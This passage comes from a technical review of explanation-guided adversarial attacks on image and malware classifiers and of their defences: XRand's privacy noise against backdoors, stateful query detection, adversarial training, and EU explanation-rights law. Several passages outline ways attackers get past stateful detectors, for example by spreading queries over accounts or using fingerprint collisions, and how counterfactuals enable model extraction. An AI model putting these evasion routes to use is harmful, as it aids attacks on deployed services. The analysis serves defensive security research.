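The guarantee comes from local differential privacy. A random procedure satisfies it with privacy budget ε if no output is more than e^ε times as likely with one input as with another. The smaller ε is, the less the output reveals about the input. XRand divides its total budget among the top k features and limits β accordingly. If ten features share a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, so each feature's ratio is at most about 1.11.

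With 1% of the training files poisoned, XRand cut the backdoor attack's success rate against a boosted-tree detector from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. Against a neural network, it cut the rate to 5.3% at ε = 10.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the explanations remain about as good as SHAP's at both settings. They use the log-odds score, which records how much the prediction changes when the 20% of features that an explanation ranks highest are erased. This is a poor test of XRand because about 470 of the detector's 2,351 features are erased, while XRand with k = 10 and τ = 50 reorders only the top 60. A feature that drops from first place to sixtieth will usually still be among the 470.

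The formula suggests a much larger loss for someone who reads only the top of the list. With τ = 50 and an equal split, a top feature keeps its place with probability at most e^(ε/k)/(e^(ε/k) + 50).

| Total budget ε, with k = 10 | Highest chance that a top feature keeps its place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 12.9% |

At the two settings that Nguyen and colleagues call faithful, XRand moves nearly all the top ten features in the overall ranking. The ranking for a single file can differ from the overall one, so its explanation may change less. But because the swaps are permanent, an analyst who gets a misleading reason will get it again each time she asks.

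XRand would probably protect less against adversarial examples than against backdoors. A backdoor attacker must choose the features before the operator trains the model, whereas someone making an adversarial example can test features on the trained model. XRand also swaps features only within the top 60, so the true top ten remain among them. An attacker who receives the model's scores could test all 60 with about 60 queries, and an attacker with a surrogate model could ignore the returned explanation.

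It is also unclear how XRand would work on photographs. A ranking over the whole training set means little when the same pixel can show a cat in one picture and a carpet in another. Two of XRand's inventors later worked on XSub. Vu and colleagues point out that such defences had mostly dealt with structured data like malware features. In images, the importance of one pixel can reveal the importance of another because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Vu and colleagues did not test XSub against XRand.

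### Looking for an attack in the queries

Most query-based attacks send the target many slightly different copies of one picture. Stateful detection catches this by storing a compact fingerprint of each recent query and flagging new queries that resemble stored ones too closely. Blacklight, a well-known example, hashes short stretches of pixel values and counts how many hashes match earlier ones.

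Honest users can also send similar pictures. A shop, for example, might submit a frame from the same security camera every few seconds. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) ran Blacklight with its default ImageNet settings on 100 sequences of camera stills, and it flagged 96 of them.

Their own method, from June 2026, adds a check on the scores. It first groups similar queries using a comparison that includes secret randomness. Once a group has 15 queries, it tracks the score of the first query's label through the group. In an attack, the "cat" score might go 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, because each query builds on the result of the last. For camera stills it might go 0.90, 0.86, 0.91, 0.88. The method then uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the scores depend on earlier ones, and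 raises an alarm if they do. The operator always has the scores, so this also works when the service returns only labels.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks with ordinary pictures and camera stills. The table shows averages over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: detection | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
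| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned by Lee and colleagues | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| New method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The 6% false alarm rate is an average, and the rate for single attacks on ImageNet went up to 9%. It is also unclear what the 6% measures, because Lee and colleagues define the false alarm rate in one place as the share of honest queries that the method flags and in another as the share of flagged queries that are honest.

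Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million queries belong to attacks, a detector that flags 6% of honest queries raises about 60,000 false alarms, and one that flags 1% raises about 10,000. An operator who suspended every flagged account would then punish mostly honest customers. The method did better when Lee and colleagues judged whole sequences of 50 queries. On both datasets, it flagged all 100 attacks and none of the 300 harmless sequences.

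The defence takes little time to run. Processing about 30,000 ImageNet queries took two and a half minutes, or roughly five milliseconds each. However, the operator has to keep records derived from customers' pictures, which may be a problem if the pictures are medical images.

### Attacks that finish before the alarm

On average, the new method detected an attack after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Many attacks would be over by then, including about half of DPAttack's on ResNet-50, the typical QuScore attack and XSub. The method doesn't check the scores at all if there are fewer than 15 similar queries.

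An explanation can help an attacker even when queries are free, because it may let the attack finish before the operator notices. Lee and colleagues didn't test this case. They used the Boundary Attack, two versions of HopSkipJump, Square Attack and SimBA, none of which uses an explanation.

Attackers who compute an explanation from queries are easier to notice, since even 150 samples for LIME require sending 150 altered copies of one picture. But LIME chooses these copies at random, without regard to earlier scores, so a defence that looks for a pattern in the scores may find none. Lee and colleagues' method correctly raised no alarm at noisy copies of a single picture, which they used as an example of harmless traffic.

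Stateful detectors have other known weaknesses. If a detector examines each account separately, an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. A fast comparison of fingerprints only approximates real similarity, so an attacker may find queries that look alike but have different fingerprints. Some attacks first estimate how much random change they need to avoid a match. One of these, OARS, succeeded against Blacklight on 35% or 55% of ImageNet pictures, depending on which attack it modified. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries against the new method's similarity check, though each test used only 20 pictures. A pure transfer-based attack avoids this kind of detection entirely by sending nothing until the picture is ready.

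### Training a model that is harder to fool

Adversarial training changes the target itself. At each step, the developer searches for the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage to each training picture, then trains the model to classify the altered picture correctly. In symbols, the developer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max J(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ within the budget,

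where J is the classification loss for picture x with correct label y.

In the three-pixel classifier, the worst change within an L∞ budget of 0.1 lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.05. Suppose adversarial training changes the weights from (2, −3, 0.5) to (1, −0.5, 0). The same picture now scores 0.45, and the worst change lowers the score only to 0.3. The input gradient still gives the attacker the best direction, but no picture within the budget gets the wrong label, so the explanation can't help the attacker find an adversarial example.

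Adversarial training also changes what explanations look like. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks look mostly like noise. This is probably because the training discourages the network from relying on faint patterns, which a small perturbation can reverse. Honest users get clearer explanations, but, as the paper's title suggests, the network may make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

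Clearer gradients could also help an attacker. If the gradient changes more slowly as the attacker alters the image, a single explanation remains useful for a larger step. And if two robust models both rely on the visible object, an explanation map from one should match the other better. But people may notice a change to the object that is large enough to flip the label.

No experiment seems to have run the same explanation-guided attack on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one network. EG-Booster's results on CIFAR-10 come closest. With a single gradient step under an L2 budget, using the explanation raised the attack's success rate by about eight percentage points on both an undefended network and a defended one. The explanation therefore still helped against the defended network, but that network was harder to fool with the explanation than the undefended one was without it.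 The two networks had different architectures, so this is only a rough comparison.

There is better evidence that adversarial training makes black-box attacks harder in general. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet that could change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness levels. LGV, one of the strongest transfer-based attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against a standard model and 2.17% of the time against a model with a defence from 2020. Newer defences brought diminishing returns.

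Attackers recovered some of the loss by using robust models as surrogates, which raised success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average. For BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with queries, the rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. This fits the idea that robust models have more in common with each other, though Djilani and colleagues didn't test explanations. It also means a developer who publishes a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate.

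*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* trains the model's explanations as well as its predictions. Its loss penalises wrong predictions, explanations that differ from the expected ones, and explanations that spread importance over too many pixels. The theoretical analysis assumes that the explanation can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

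Limiting how much a small perturbation can change an explanation helps honest users, who don't want a different explanation because of a speck of dust. But if a small perturbation still changes the label, the same limit keeps the explanation nearly unchanged. The attacker then gets a matching explanation map without extra effort, and a detector that looks for unusual changes in the map has less change to detect.

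### What European law requires operators to explain

An operator can't always withhold explanations. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

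Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it isn't clear whether the amendment postpones it too.

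Neither law requires an input gradient or a map of pixel importance, and a service that only labels holiday photographs would normally fall outside both rights. An operator can therefore explain a decision in words to the person it affects, without attaching an explanation to every response. This is probably the least burdensome protection against EGTA and XSub, because an attacker would need a real decision for each explanation, while honest users who only wanted to understand their own case lose very little.

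The court considered that it might be enough for the company to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if her debts had been €2,000 lower. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It is more useful to attackers because they learn from it directly which change flips the decision, though lowering a debt is harder than editing a pixel. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used counterfactuals to copy a classifier of census records, reaching about 93% agreement with the target after 1,000 queries.

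Adding noise to counterfactuals can reduce model extraction towards the level achieved without them, but an applicant who follows a noisy counterfactual might pay off the €2,000 it specifies and be refused again. XRand has a similar problem, because a lender using it would give some applicants reasons it had deliberately ranked too high. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain the principles actually applied.
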